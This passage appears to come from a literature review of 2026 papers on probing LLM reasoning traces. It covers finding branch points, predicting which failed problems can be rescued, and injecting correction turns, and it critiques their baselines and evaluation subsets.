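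Classifiers trained on four settings then had to find these sentences in a fifth. Hidden states gave AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.71, and measures of attention did about as well, while word counts reached at most 0.54. This is a good result for internal signals, and the labels are far less noisy than in the mathematics study. But the comparison has no position-only baseline, which matters when the target tends to come late. Word counts are also a weak substitute for a model that reads the text.

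*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a correct trace in which a probe located the part where the outcome was still unsettled. All ten branching points selected with the probe fell in the first 26% of the trace, where the continuation value moved between 0.62 and 1.00. Six of the ten points selected by token uncertainty fell in the last part, where every sampled continuation succeeded. This is a single published example, so it doesn't show how often the probe works.

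### Predicting which failures can be rescued

It may be enough to know which failed problems are worth another attempt, and what kind of attempt to make. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) predict this in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* by comparing the token probabilities of failed traces with those of an earlier version of the same model. The options are to retry, to sample more randomly at one point, or to mix the model's logits with the earlier version's. Three features of the probabilities determine which of the last two a problem gets.

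The paper's rule rescued 37.3% of failed problems, and plain retrying rescued 37.2%. The paper emphasises a gain of 12.2 percentage points on a subset called "Steerable-Hard", which makes up 37% of the problems. But a problem is included only if retrying fails at least half the time and some other method beats it by at least five points, so membership depends on the results. Because the rule never uses plain retrying, this definition gives it an advantage. On the remaining problems it did 7.2 points worse than retrying, which cancels the gain. A system could benefit from the rule only if it could identify the subset beforehand.

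There is better evidence that the features contain useful information. When the researchers used them to group problems, retrying rescued 65.1% of the problems in one group and 39.6% in another. That helps in deciding whether a retry is worthwhile, but it doesn't show where a trace went wrong.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut a failed trace at a chosen point, discard what follows and have the model continue from there. A small network picks the point from the hidden states of a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model run on the trace, so the network is closer to a small PRM than to a probe of the reasoning model. Its training reward is the share of new continuations that reach the right answer. The cut therefore has to leave a promising prefix, but it need not fall exactly at the unrecoverable step.

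Inserting "Wait" or an instruction into the model's own text barely changed the success rate, but putting the same instruction in a new user message raised it substantially. Across four models and six benchmarks, the full method raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. With Qwen3-4B, 32 ordinary attempts solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems at least once, while 16 attempts with corrections solved 21.

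Some of this gain may come from finishing within the token limit, since the instruction is to give a concise solution. Even so, the model could solve several problems that 32 ordinary attempts had failed to solve. A prefix that looks unrecoverable under plain continuation may be recoverable when someone interrupts the model, so the labels used by Subhnil and colleagues apply to plain continuation and don't mark a fixed limit on what the model can do.
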